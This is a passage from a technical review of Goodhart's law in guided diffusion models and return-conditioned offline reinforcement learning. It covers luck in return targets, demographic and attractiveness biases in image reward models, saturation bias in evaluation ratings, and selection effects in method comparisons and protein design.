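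Other recent methods do not change the denoising steps. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the distribution of the starting noise so that denoising turns it into high-value plans. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) considers planners that generate several candidates and keep the one a critic rates highest. The critic then has two different tasks, identifying valuable plans and rejecting impossible ones. The paper adds a separate measure of feasibility, learned from the recordings, and combines it with the critic's rating. A separate check makes sense in mazes, where a route through a wall reaches the goal sooner and could look more valuable than any real route.

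### Classifying the outcomes

Requesting a return higher than any in the training data is always a case of extremal Goodhart. The proxy is the return the user requests, the goal is the return the agent collects, and the request lies outside the range where the network learned how the two are related. If some behaviour could earn the requested return, more data could in principle teach the network to reach it, so the failure is model insufficiency. If no behaviour could earn it, more data would not help, and the failure is a change of regime. RvS's collapse on HalfCheetah's medium data was model insufficiency, since the same method reached 83.4 with the same target when the training data included expert recordings.

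The type of Goodhart failure doesn't determine how much harm results. If the network ignores an excessive target, the agent behaves as it would without one. If performance levels off, the agent repeats roughly the best behaviour in its recordings. In both cases the return no longer matches the target, but the agent loses little or nothing compared with a reasonable target. Serious losses occur when the network extrapolates and outputs actions that work badly together, or plans that the environment doesn't allow.

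The exact tilted distribution gives impossible routes zero probability, so they need a separate check. In the test with only a start and a goal, every plan already had the required endpoints, so crossing a wall did not improve the match to the condition. Those failures are errors of the sampler or the learned model, not Goodhart effects. When a planner is guided toward high return, a shortcut through a wall may raise the critic's estimate, which would make the failure an extremal Goodhart failure. Lee and Choi did not report the critic's estimates for the impossible plans, so the share of failures that are extremal is unknown.

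Only impossible plans are easy to notice, because anyone with a map can see before the robot moves that the route crosses a wall. When the network ignores the target or performance levels off, the robot moves normally and may do as well as anything in its recordings, so a single run doesn't reveal that the last increase in the target had no effect. Detecting either failure requires runs at several targets, including low ones. If the return follows low targets and then stops rising, performance has levelled off, and if the return is the same at every target, the network is ignoring the target. RvS's collapse shows up only as a poor return when the robot runs, because each action looks valid on its own.

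## Features and luck that accompany the condition

A planner can also fail when given a target return within the range of the data, because some of the recorded trajectories that reached it were lucky. Similarly, an image reward model can learn to score a feature itself highly, such as an attractive face, if the training pictures that people rated highly shared it. Such failures are causal Goodhart only if someone intervenes rather than just selects.

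### Selection and intervention

Exact guidance only selects among outputs that the unguided model could have produced. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) similarly describes conditioning a diffusion model on reward as filtering low-reward samples out of the original distribution, not searching for high-reward ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe cases in which someone selects on a metric after misreading the causes behind it. Suppose a hidden variable X raises both the metric and the goal, but the regulator believes the metric reflects the goal directly. Among states with the same X, the metric and the goal are uncorrelated, so once selection has fixed X, selecting harder on the metric no longer helps. This resembles extremal Goodhart. If the metric has an extra cause unrelated to the goal, that cause adds noise and makes regressional Goodhart worse. Neither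 case is causal Goodhart, because the regulator has not changed how anything works.

An intervention can break a relationship that the regulator understands perfectly. In one example, a regulator uses a model of wind speed to place windmills, and the windmills slow the wind. Carrying out a plan is also an intervention, and the record doesn't show what happens when someone deliberately repeats a successful action.

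### A gamble that sometimes reaches the target

Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble and a steady action. The gamble returns 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, so it averages 30. The steady action returns 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 60, so it averages 64. The recorded policy chose each action half the time. A user asks for a return of 100, which a fifth of the recorded episodes reached.

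Exact guidance multiplies each action's probability by the wth power of its chance of returning 100. This makes the gamble 3^w times as likely as the steady action.

| w | Share of gambles | Chance of returning 100 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 47 |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 38.5 |
| 3 | 96% | 29% | 31 |

The chance of hitting the target rises with w while the expected return falls. A user who needs exactly 100, perhaps to pay a debt, is better off at w = 3, but a user who asked for 100 because they wanted a high return is worse off. That user would have done better to ask for 60. Only the steady action ever returned 60, so the agent would always choose it and average 64.

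Conditioning on a return of 100 selects recorded episodes in which the agent gambled and won. When the agent acts, it can choose to gamble but can't control the outcome, so it wins only 30 per cent of the time. This failure is classified as causal because the loss appears only when someone acts on the selection.

This failure can also be described as regressional Goodhart if the recorded return is treated as the action's average plus luck, so that selecting high returns also selects luck. But if luck varied equally and normally for every action, the result would be disappointing returns, not a worse choice of action. The expected return falls here because the gamble's luck varies more. The regressional description is accurate for someone ranking past episodes, but it leaves out the step that turns luck into an error. A user who could keep the selected episodes would lose nothing.

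### When a higher weight helps

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) and *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) study this failure in Decision Transformer and related methods. These methods always use w = 1, so the failure doesn't require strong guidance.

In one example from Paster and colleagues, a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble averages −2.5 but returns 1 half the time. Yang and colleagues compare a sure return of 10 with a 1 per cent chance of 100. In another of their examples, one slot-machine arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.1. The recorded policy pulled the better arm only a tenth of the time, so the two arms appear equally often among the recorded wins.

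The exact tilt shows what guidance would do in each case:

| Example and target | Expected return at w = 1 | Expected return at w = 3 | Best action's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble or steady action, target 100 | 38.5 | 31 | 64 |
| Safe 1 or gamble, target 1 | −0.17 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Two arms, target 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Sure 10 or 1% chance of 100, target 100 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Stronger guidance helps when the better action is also more likely to produce exactly the requested return. This is always true when a single choice can only win or lose, because the chance of winning is the expected return. Stronger guidance almost fixes the failure with the two arms, improves the result with the safe action, changes nothing with the 1 per cent chance, and worsens the result in the first example.

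This fits the guarantee from Frans and colleagues, which covers weights that never decrease as an action's advantage rises. In the first example, the steady action has an advantage of 17 and the gamble one of −17, yet the gamble receives the larger weight. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a return target in such a case, though it would cover a condition based on the advantage itself.

### Experiments in environments with chance

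Most benchmarks for offline planning involve little or no chance, which hides the problem, so Paster and colleagues built three tasks in which luck matters. They compared Decision Transformer with their own method, ESPER, and with Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of conditioning on a return. The highest possible average return was 1 in every task.

In the gambling task, Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at its best target, while Conservative Q-Learning and ESPER reached 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the agent earns 1 for building a tile of 128, Decision Transformer reached 0.57, Conservative Q-Learning 0.70 and ESPER 0.81. In Connect Four, the opponent sometimes neglects the rightmost column, and one of the policies that supplied the data always played that column. ESPER reached 0.99 and Conservative Q-Learning 0.61. The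 paper gives conflicting figures for Decision Transformer, 0.8 in its table and at most 0.2 in its text, so the size of ESPER's improvement over it is unclear.

Increasing the training set for the game 2048 from 5 per cent of its 5 million frames to all of them did not improve the return-conditioned agent, but it did move ESPER's returns closer to their targets. This is evidence against classifying the failure as model insufficiency, a form of extremal Goodhart that more data would in principle cure. Even a network that learned the recorded conditional probabilities perfectly would still gamble.

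Suppose such a network matches those probabilities exactly and the goal occurs in the data. Paster and colleagues also prove that the network then achieves the goal reliably if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's own probabilities unchanged. A target of 100 fails this test in the gambling example, because conditioning on it raises the gamble's chance of winning from 0.3 to 1.

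### Remedies that remove luck from the condition

ESPER replaces the return of each trajectory with an average. It first sorts the trajectories into clusters, training the sorting network against a second network that tries to predict the environment's next state. Training penalizes the sorting network whenever the cluster label helps this prediction, so a label can record which action the agent took but not whether the action was lucky. ESPER then calculates the average return in each cluster and trains the policy on these averages. With the gamble and the steady action, the averages would be 30 and 64, and a request for 64 would produce the steady action. A request for 100 would now be outside the range of the training conditions, so this remedy can turn a hidden failure into a more visible one, an unreachable target.

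Yang and colleagues object that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, and a policy conditioned on that average may blend them. Their method conditions on a learned summary of the episode's future. Training penalizes the summary for containing information about the next reward or state that the history and current action don't already provide. To act, the agent draws many possible summaries, estimates the average return for each, and follows the one with the highest estimate.

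With the two arms, this method came close to the best possible return at every payout probability tested. On FrozenLake, a grid game where the agent may slip sideways, it performed about the same as Decision Transformer when the data were good. When 70 per cent of the recorded actions were random, Decision Transformer barely improved on plain imitation, while this method still learned reasonable policies. Its guarantee assumes perfect training and data that match the environment. The method also doesn't learn to combine the good parts of different mediocre trajectories.

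Earlier methods used a KL penalty to limit how much information about the future the summary contains. Yang and colleagues argue that a strong penalty removes useful information about the agent's actions, while a weak one leaves in information about luck. This happens because the penalty limits the total amount of information, regardless of whether it concerns things the agent controls.

### Luck in diffusion planners

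A more recent planner, *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026), uses a critic trained to predict the full distribution of a plan's returns as a set of quantiles. At each denoising step, the gradient of a chosen summary of this distribution shifts the plan, just as a classifier's gradient shifts an image. A cautious user can raise the average of the worst outcomes, and a risk-seeking user can raise the average of the best.

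The worst tenth of outcomes averages 0 for the gamble and 60 for the steady action, so cautious guidance steers towards the steady action. The best 30 per cent averages 100 for the gamble and 73 for the steady action, so risk-seeking guidance steers towards the gamble. The user thus chooses an attitude to risk openly, whereas a target return of 100 imposes one without the user noticing. On robot tasks with added risks, Gong reports higher returns, better worst-case results and fewer safety violations than earlier methods achieved.

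The protection is probably incomplete, because the planner generates a sequence of future states and a separate network works out the actions. If winning the gamble leads to a particular state, a plan can include that state, and the critic will rate the plan as though the agent could choose to win. The predicted distribution accounts for luck after the planned states but not the luck needed to reach them.

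A planner can keep lucky future states out of its plans by generating only what the agent controls. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (2026) reports an "optimism bias" in diffusion planning for active search, where an agent searches for hidden targets using few measurements. Its model generates only a sequence of actions, conditioned on the agent's current beliefs.

### Features that raise image rewards

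Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, looked for a bias in the human judgements used to train image reward models. They showed 47 people sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Of the two real photographs in each set, both groups tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, though this tendency was weaker in the group that judged quality.

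Mannering and colleagues then edited 100 faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, to produce 16,000 images. For four of the five preference-trained reward models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the rating, at 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30, whose training data was collected under instructions that put less emphasis on personal taste. Two comparison models not trained on human preferences didn't show this pattern. Because the edits changed the faces directly, they are better evidence that the ratings respond to attractiveness than a correlation across ordinary photographs would be. One reward model also rated attractive faces higher in real photographs, so flaws in the edits can't explain the whole effect.

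In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues found similar effects for race and gender in closely matched images. The reward models tended to give higher ratings when the person's gender matched that of most workers in the occupation. They had apparently learned which people usually appear with a job title. Two of them, HPS and ImageReward, generally rated images of White people highest, even with prompts such as "dishonest".

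Exact reward guidance would amplify these preferences without any intervention. Suppose half of ordinary portraits show attractive faces, and a reward model adds 0.3 to their ratings regardless of quality. Exact guidance at λ = 5 multiplies the odds of an attractive face by e^1.5, which raises the share of such portraits to 82 per cent. At λ = 10 the share is 95 per cent. Each portrait may still be an ordinary output, so the error is regressional for someone who wants a single good picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues say that best-of-n sampling likewise applies a demographically skewed filter.

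It is an error only if attractiveness isn't part of the goal. Someone who just wants a picture people like may be getting what they asked for. The conflict is clearest when the prompt asks for something else.

### Results from fine-tuning and from noise optimization

The experiments that optimized images against these rewards mostly used methods other than guidance, such as fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, and noise optimization, which keeps the weights fixed and searches for starting noise that leads to a highly rated image. Guidance instead changes the steps between the noise and the image.

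| Finding | Method |
|---|---|
| Faces become more attractive, younger and more often female (Mannering and colleagues) | Fine-tuning |
| A prompt for an unattractive face produces an attractive one (Mannering and colleagues) | Noise optimization |
| Perceived race changes and images become more sexualized (Abdel Magid and colleagues) | Noise optimization |
| People appear unasked and styles drift towards animation (Liu and colleagues) | Fine-tuning |
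| Backgrounds become simpler or disappear (Liang and colleagues) | Fine-tuning |
| The reward rises, with no check for unwanted features (Liang and colleagues) | Guidance |

Mannering and colleagues gave three image models the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimized the noise for 20 steps with the reward model HPSv2.1. A separate network rated attractiveness from 0 to 1. For PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 while the reward rose from 0.284 to 0.348. This is a clear Goodhart effect because the reward is supposed to measure fit to the prompt as well as quality, yet it rose as the fit got worse.

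Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender, and chose starting noise that produced people of different groups. After they optimized the images with HPS, a classifier labelled 89 per cent of the initially non-White people as White, compared with 76 per cent for ImageReward. When they minimized the reward instead, non-White people mostly kept their original labels, so the shift seems to come from increasing the reward rather than from a general drift in the image models. In a separate test with prompts that specified race and gender, optimizing with another reward model, PickScore, increased the share of images that a filter flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

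The example of unrequested people comes from *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), in which Liu, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 by reinforcement learning. Early in training, their reward and a separate preference rating rose together, but later the separate rating stalled or fell. By step 780, the model was adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and it tended towards an anime style unless the prompt asked for realism. Liu and colleagues noticed that their reward model gave higher ratings to images with people.

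The only result in the table from guidance comes from *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026). Liang, Zhang and Yang trained a critic to predict the final reward from a half-finished image, then followed its gradient during sampling. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one guided image scored higher on HPSv2.1, on average, than the best of several unguided ones. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 it did not, although guidance still raised the score. They had already fine-tuned both models, and they measured only rewards in this test. It is unknown how much guidance alone adds attractive faces or unrequested people, and no one has measured how these features change with λ.

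### Why a KL penalty mainly delays the problem

Fine-tuning often includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Liang and colleagues found that the penalty slowed the rise in reward, but that runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards. They conclude that the penalty mainly delays hacking. Liu and colleagues also found that a KL penalty and other restraints on training delayed hacking.

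The theory of exact guidance suggests a reason. The tilted distribution maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, so a stronger penalty corresponds to a smaller λ. If a reward favours attractive faces, every positive λ increases their share. The penalty determines the size of the increase but does not distinguish useful features from those that merely accompany them. The same is true of the penalty in the planners that Yang and colleagues criticize.

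Using several rewards helps somewhat more. When Liang and colleagues optimized only for the correct objects in a picture, backgrounds often disappeared. Adding a preference reward restored richer scenes, but reward hacking returned after enough training, so they recommend stopping training early.

Another option is to correct the reward itself. Mannering and colleagues adjusted each rating by a multiple of the face's predicted attractiveness, choosing the multiple so that ratings changed little but were less predictive of attractiveness. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 rating from 0.33 to 0.09. They tested the correction on finished images and didn't use the corrected reward to generate new ones. The method also requires someone to identify the unwanted feature first.

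### Whether changing pixels is an intervention

If the whole image counts as the state of the world in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, a gradient step moves to a different image, which the reward model rates by the same rule as before. Causal Goodhart would require manipulating the metric, which here means overwriting the rating, so on this strict reading no gradient step on pixels qualifies. An image that gains an attractive face shows regressional Goodhart if it stays inside the support and extremal Goodhart if it falls outside.

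The failure is instead causal if the state consists of separate features, such as the face, the lighting and the focus. Attractiveness and quality may go together in photographs because a careful photographer attends to both styling and focus. A gradient step can change the face without changing the focus. It then raises the rating without the photographer's care, which would also have raised quality, just as padding a response raises its reward without improving it.

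The feature-based reading is more useful because one can test it by comparing optimized images with unguided images that have equally high ratings. If the faces in both sets are equally attractive, selection is enough to explain the change. If the optimized faces are more attractive, the optimizer has added something beyond selection.

The figures from Mannering and colleagues show that this test is practical for SDXL-Turbo but not for PixArt-α. For SDXL-Turbo, noise optimization raised the average reward from 0.282 to 0.309, about two standard deviations. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, the 5 per cent of ordinary images with the highest rewards would have about the same average. One could compare their attractiveness with that of the optimized images, which was 0.69, up from 0.49 before optimization. For PixArt-α, the reward rose by about seven standard deviations, which ordinary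 sampling would almost never reach, so selection can't supply a comparison.

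## What evaluation ratings show and hide

Guidance raises the guide's own rating whether or not the output improves, so we can't use that rating to find the guide's mistakes. Detecting artifacts requires another measure, and each of the common ones misses some artifacts.

### What each measure registers

| Measure | What it registers | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Differences from real images in average features and spread | Lost diversity and distorted images, without telling them apart |
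| Recall | How much of the real variety the samples cover | Lost diversity (mainly extremal) |
| Saturation and contrast | Vivid colours and harsh light | Oversaturation (mainly sampler error) |
| Preference models | Fit to the prompt and general appeal of one image | Missing or wrong objects |
| People | Whatever they can see in the images | Oversaturation, missing objects, and sameness in a grid of samples |
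| Measurement of the goal itself | The value that the user wanted | A shortfall of any type, including regressional |

Two measures can rank the same sets of images in opposite order. *Guidance Matters* used Stable Diffusion XL to compare ordinary CFG with Z-Sampling, which repeatedly takes a denoising step and then partly undoes it at a lower guidance weight. On 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, Z-Sampling worsened FID from 13.56 to 17.32 but improved the HPS v2 preference model's rating from 28.73 to 29.56.

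Recall is sensitive to variety but not necessarily to colour, as APG's results on Stable Diffusion XL showed. Preference models rate one image at a time, so they can't detect similarity between images. On a benchmark that scores alignment and diversity separately, raising w from 5.5 to 10 increased alignment with the prompt from 0.564 to 0.594 and reduced diversity from 0.440 to 0.404.

People notice garish colours immediately but can miss faint pixel patterns. Most methods that optimize a reward during sampling work on pixels or on a compressed version of the image. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) argues that this makes the methods prone to raising the reward through meaningless noise. A viewer would then see an ordinary picture and have no reason to doubt its high rating. A second reward model could reveal the problem if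 it doesn't respond to the same noise.

None of these measures can identify causal or adversarial Goodhart without further evidence, because both depend on how the output came about.

### Preference models favour large guidance weights

For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", HPS v2 gave images from Stable Diffusion XL these ratings:

| w | 5.5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 31.45 | 32.23 | 32.57 | 32.60 |

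The images got visibly worse at the higher weights, but the rating never fell. Over 100 prompts, most of the ratings that *Guidance Matters* tested rose as the guidance weight w increased from 5.5 to 20. The exceptions were PickScore and an aesthetics predictor that scores the image without using the prompt.

Part of the rise is deserved, because stronger guidance improves the fit to the prompt. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks for the right objects, numbers and colours, CFG scored 55.8 per cent at w = 5.5 and 59.6 per cent at about w = 14. But higher saturation also raises ratings by itself. *Guidance Matters* took 20 real photographs and changed only their saturation. HPS v2 ratings increased significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and so did ImageReward ratings. Better prompt fit can't explain this, because the content of the photographs didn't change.

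*Guidance Matters* suggests that the models learned this from their training data, since people tend to like colourful pictures. If so, people did prefer more colour within the range they judged, but the models extend that preference to pictures people would find garish. That would be extremal Goodhart in the evaluation, even where sampler error causes the oversaturation.

### Comparing methods at the same effective weight

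When a new guidance method beats CFG at w = 5.5, it may have improved the direction of guidance or only made it stronger. To separate these explanations, *Guidance Matters* calculates an effective guidance weight. Let ε_u be the network's unconditional noise prediction, Δ the conditional prediction minus the unconditional one, and ε* the prediction that the method uses. Then

ε* − ε_u = w_e Δ + a part orthogonal to Δ

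w_e = ⟨ε* − ε_u, Δ⟩ / ‖Δ‖²

If Δ is (1, 0) and a method moves the prediction by (8, 3), the effective weight w_e is 8. The 3 is orthogonal to Δ, so CFG could not produce it at any weight. For CFG, the orthogonal part is zero and w_e equals w. The paper averages w_e over the sampling steps and then runs CFG again at that average.

*Guidance Matters* tested eight methods this way. SAG, PAG and SEG blur or disturb the network's attention to get a weaker prediction, then push away from it. FreeU amplifies some of the network's internal features, and CFG++ treats guidance as an inverse problem. The other three are Z-Sampling, APG and TDG. The paper introduces TDG to demonstrate the bias. The table shows how often each method's image got a higher rating than CFG's, over 3,200 prompts on Stable Diffusion XL. The last column averages the win rates for HPS v2, ImageReward, PickScore, the CLIP score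 and the aesthetics predictor.

| Method | Effective weight | HPS v2 wins against CFG at w = 5.5 | HPS v2 wins against matched CFG | Average wins, before → after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% | 70% → 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% | 61% → 53% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% | 60% → 53% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68% | 65% | 53% → 51% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70% | 66% | 52% → 49% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67% | 47% | 56% → 48% |
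| FreeU | 7.4 | 63% | 50% | 47% → 42% |
| APG | 13.3 | 18% | 19% | 41% → 41% |

All eight methods had an effective weight above 5.5. Matching the weight reduced the HPS v2 win rate by 12 to 20 percentage points for five of them. TDG and FreeU lost their whole advantage.

*Guidance Matters* says that all the methods suffer severely, which overstates these results. PAG and SEG lost at most 5 points, and five methods still won at least 64 per cent of the comparisons on HPS v2. The conclusion that most methods hardly improve on CFG depends on the average over five ratings, where only Z-Sampling stays clearly ahead. Z-Sampling and *Guidance Matters* appear to share some authors, so an outside replication would be useful. Z-Sampling's advantage also didn't carry over to the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it won 40 per cent of the HPS v2 comparisons against ordinary CFG and 36 per cent against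 matched CFG on 100 prompts.

An average weight also doesn't account for timing, although guidance of the same strength can have different effects early and late in sampling. All these win rates come from automatic ratings, not human judges. Matching removes the advantage a method gets from stronger guidance, but the method can still benefit from other features that raise its automatic ratings.

### Why a correction for saturation can lose

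APG, which was designed to remove excess saturation, had the lowest HPS v2 win rate of the eight methods. It did better on ratings that respond less to colour, winning 47 per cent of comparisons on PickScore and 51 per cent on the aesthetics predictor. *Guidance Matters* concludes that APG's other ratings are lower because its images are less saturated, and so don't reflect its real quality.

This explanation fits the experiment with recoloured photographs, but the paper's figures for APG on Stable Diffusion XL are hard to reconcile. On the set of 100 prompts, APG won only 20 per cent of the HPS v2 comparisons, yet its average rating was higher than CFG's (28.70 against 28.51). For both figures to be right, APG's average win would have to be more than four times as large as its average loss. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 the figures are consistent. APG won 11 per cent of the comparisons and had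 a lower average rating than CFG (26.03 against 26.25), so the penalty is better established on this older model.

The effective weight also doesn't reflect APG's correction, which makes images less saturated. On Stable Diffusion XL, APG had an effective weight of 13 to 15 at a nominal weight of 15. Two methods can therefore have the same effective weight and produce very different colours.

### A method built to win

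TDG, or Transcendent Diffusion Guidance, blanks out a random half of the prompt's tokens to get a third, weaker prediction. It then pushes away from both this prediction and the unconditional one. Its settings came from a grid search for the highest win rate against CFG on HPS v2. As the table shows, TDG's advantage disappeared when CFG ran at the same effective weight.

*Guidance Matters* concludes that TDG does not improve images in practice. The GenEval scores are some evidence against this, since TDG scored 58.3 per cent and the matched CFG baseline scored 57.2 per cent. But the difference is small, and TDG was worse at giving the right colour to the right object. The paper does show that a method can look good in a standard comparison mainly because it strengthens guidance.

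Choosing the best settings from a grid also adds regressional error, because the winner is partly the luckiest. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies this in language-model systems that repeatedly propose and test changes to themselves. If the best-measured of K candidates wins, its measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by

(1 − h²) · σ · κ_K

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that is real, and κ_K is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose 16 settings are all exactly as good as CFG, and a researcher tests each on 100 prompts. Then h² is 0, σ is 5 percentage points and κ_K is 1.77, so the best setting appears to win 59 per cent of the time. Testing every setting on the same prompts would usually make this error smaller, because the settings would share some of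 their luck. With 3,200 prompts the figure is at most about 52 per cent, so luck can't explain TDG's 67 per cent.

Keeping only the changes that appear to help makes the error worse. If a change truly reduces quality by e, and its measured effect has normal noise with standard deviation e, it has only about a 16 per cent chance of appearing to help. When it does, its measured effect exceeds its true effect by 1.53e on average, so the harmful change appears to improve quality by about half of e. The same would happen in any field where researchers publish only the methods that beat a baseline.

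### Researchers and the cobra effect

The researchers who develop and compare image samplers have goals of their own, although a sampler itself contains no second agent. Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures caused by incentives as adversarial Goodhart and call them cobra effects. In a cobra effect, a regulator rewards an agent for a high value of some metric, which adds that metric to the agent's original goal.

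"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" distinguishes two forms of cobra effect. In a normal cobra effect, the agent raises the metric by changing a cause that the regulator hadn't observed or had treated as constant, such as cobra breeding in the bounty story. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects, which worsens regressional error or leads to extremal Goodhart.

Both forms can occur in research on guidance. The regulator is the research community, which wants better images and uses ratings such as HPS v2 to judge new methods. The agent is a researcher who benefits when a method rates well. Comparing a new method with CFG at its default weight assumes that guidance strength is constant, so a method that raises the effective weight without improving the images produces a normal cobra effect. Searching many settings for the highest rating produces the non-causal form.

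On this reading, the research process can be a case of adversarial Goodhart even when none of the images is, because researchers can use a rating that favours oversaturated images to win a comparison. The oversaturation itself is still mostly sampler error.

A cobra effect requires an incentive and goals that don't fully match, but not deceit. The tests show that these methods raise the effective weight and that most of them lose part of their advantage when CFG gets the same weight, but not that the inventors knew this. *Guidance Matters* itself describes the bias as overlooked and says that many methods raise the weight implicitly. For example, pushing away from a weakened prediction also pushes partly along Δ, so the effective weight rises even if nobody has looked at HPS v2.

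TDG is the only one of the eight designed to exploit the bias, and its designers say so in the paper. APG is evidence that researchers don't simply follow the incentive to raise ratings, since its inventors made a correction that can reduce its wins on popular ones. Records of how researchers chose their settings would be better evidence of intent. A team that saw its images become garish and kept raising the guidance strength because HPS v2 improved would have exploited the rating knowingly, but a team that honestly kept whatever rated best could publish the same results.

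### A shortfall that looks normal

Regressional error is not visible in the output. A guided protein may have a plausible sequence and fold normally but glow half as brightly as the model predicted. Only measuring the goal itself, independently of the guide, can reveal this.

Regressional, extremal and causal failures all make outputs fall short, so a shortfall alone isn't enough to identify the error as regressional. Exact guidance helps to distinguish them because its tilt depends only on the proxy. The tilt changes how often each proxy value occurs, but not the distribution of the goal among outputs with that value. One can therefore plot the goal against the prediction for ordinary outputs first. If the sampler is exact, guided outputs should scatter around the same curve.

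In the Gaussian baseline with equal variances, outputs with a predicted value of 4 have an average true value of 2. If guided outputs with the same prediction averaged only 1, regressional error would account for 2 of the 3 units between the predicted and true values. The remaining unit would have to come from the sampler, for example because it raises the proxy in a way that ordinary outputs don't. Only about one ordinary output in 430 has a predicted value of 4 or more, so this test needs many measurements even at moderate guidance strength. Beyond the range that ordinary outputs cover, extending the curve is guesswork, so the test can no longer separate regressional from extremal error.

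### Guiding with one reward and rating with another

For images, a second reward model is a common substitute for measuring the goal. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards an aesthetic rating or PickScore and rated the results with HPSv2 and ImageReward. In their tests, fine-tuned models mostly had high target rewards but low diversity and poor ratings on the other rewards. Ordinary guidance preserved diversity and the other ratings but barely raised the target reward.

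The paper's own method, DAS, develops several candidate images at once. At each step, it scores the candidates by predicted reward and by how well they fit the original model, then copies the more promising ones and drops the others. With enough candidates, it samples from the tilted distribution.

In one experiment, each method could query the aesthetic rating only 1,024 times and had to learn a substitute reward from the results. The table compares DAS with SEIKO, a fine-tuning method. Both use the same kind of substitute reward. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between images.

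| Method | Aesthetic rating (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |

SEIKO scored slightly higher than DAS on the target, but DAS scored much higher on ImageReward, which neither method had optimized. In the example images, SEIKO also distorted the animals named in the prompts.

Another test suggests that such damage can come from the sampler. DAS normally starts with almost no guidance and increases it to full strength, much like the damping schedule of Dandapanthula and Boffi. When Kim and colleagues removed this gradual increase, ImageReward ratings were low even with 32 candidates. With it, four or eight candidates were enough for high ratings on both the target aesthetic reward and ImageReward. The gradual increase also kept half-finished images closer to the region that the model had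 learned. Both versions used the same aesthetic reward, so errors in that reward can't explain the difference by themselves, and the low ImageReward ratings mainly reflected a problem with the sampler.

A second reward reveals only the errors it doesn't share with the proxy. Suppose the proxy is G + C + X and the second reward is G + C + Y, where G is the goal, C is a shared error, and X and Y are separate errors. If all four are independent normal variables with variance 1, exact guidance of strength λ raises the proxy by 3λ, the second reward by 2λ and the goal by λ. The proxy therefore overstates the gain in the goal by 2λ, but comparing it with the second reward reveals only λ of that error.

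Two reward models are likely to share errors when both learned from human preferences. HPS v2 and ImageReward both give higher scores to saturated colours, and several preference models give higher scores to attractive faces. A high rating from a second preference model is therefore weaker evidence than a direct check of the feature the user wants, such as the number of objects in the picture.

### Independent tests of designed proteins

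In protein design, the goal is "fitness", a useful property that a laboratory can measure, such as an enzyme's activity. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tests guidance when only a few hundred laboratory measurements are available. A predictor trained on these measurements serves as the reward for guidance.

A separate model, the oracle, rated the fitness of the designs. For TrpB, an enzyme in which 15 positions could vary, the oracle was trained on 75,618 measurements and tested on another 23,313. For the fluorescent protein CreiLOV, in which all 119 positions could vary, it was trained on 6,842 and tested on 2,401. Guided diffusion models consistently found proteins with high fitness according to the oracle.

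This setup resembles the "gold" reward model of Gao and colleagues, because a better-informed model checks a weaker one. Comparing the two models' predictions for the same designs would estimate the shortfall. The estimate could be too small, since the oracle is also learned and may share some of the guide's errors. Yang and colleagues note that most earlier studies optimized substitute rewards or had large amounts of labelled data, so it was unclear how well the methods would work in real laboratory campaigns.

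A designer can also estimate the uncertainty of predictions before testing designs in the laboratory. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) uses such estimates to choose the settings of a design algorithm, balancing high predicted fitness against low uncertainty. Yang and colleagues use their ensemble of predictors for a related purpose, since a prediction is less reliable where the members disagree.

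Laboratory tests show that guided designs can work. In *PRO‐LDM* (2025), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used classifier-free guidance with fitness labels and adjusted the guidance weight to reach proteins unlike those in the training data. They produced a new variant of green fluorescent protein that was brighter, more soluble and more stable. But one successful variant doesn't show how far guided designs fall short on average.

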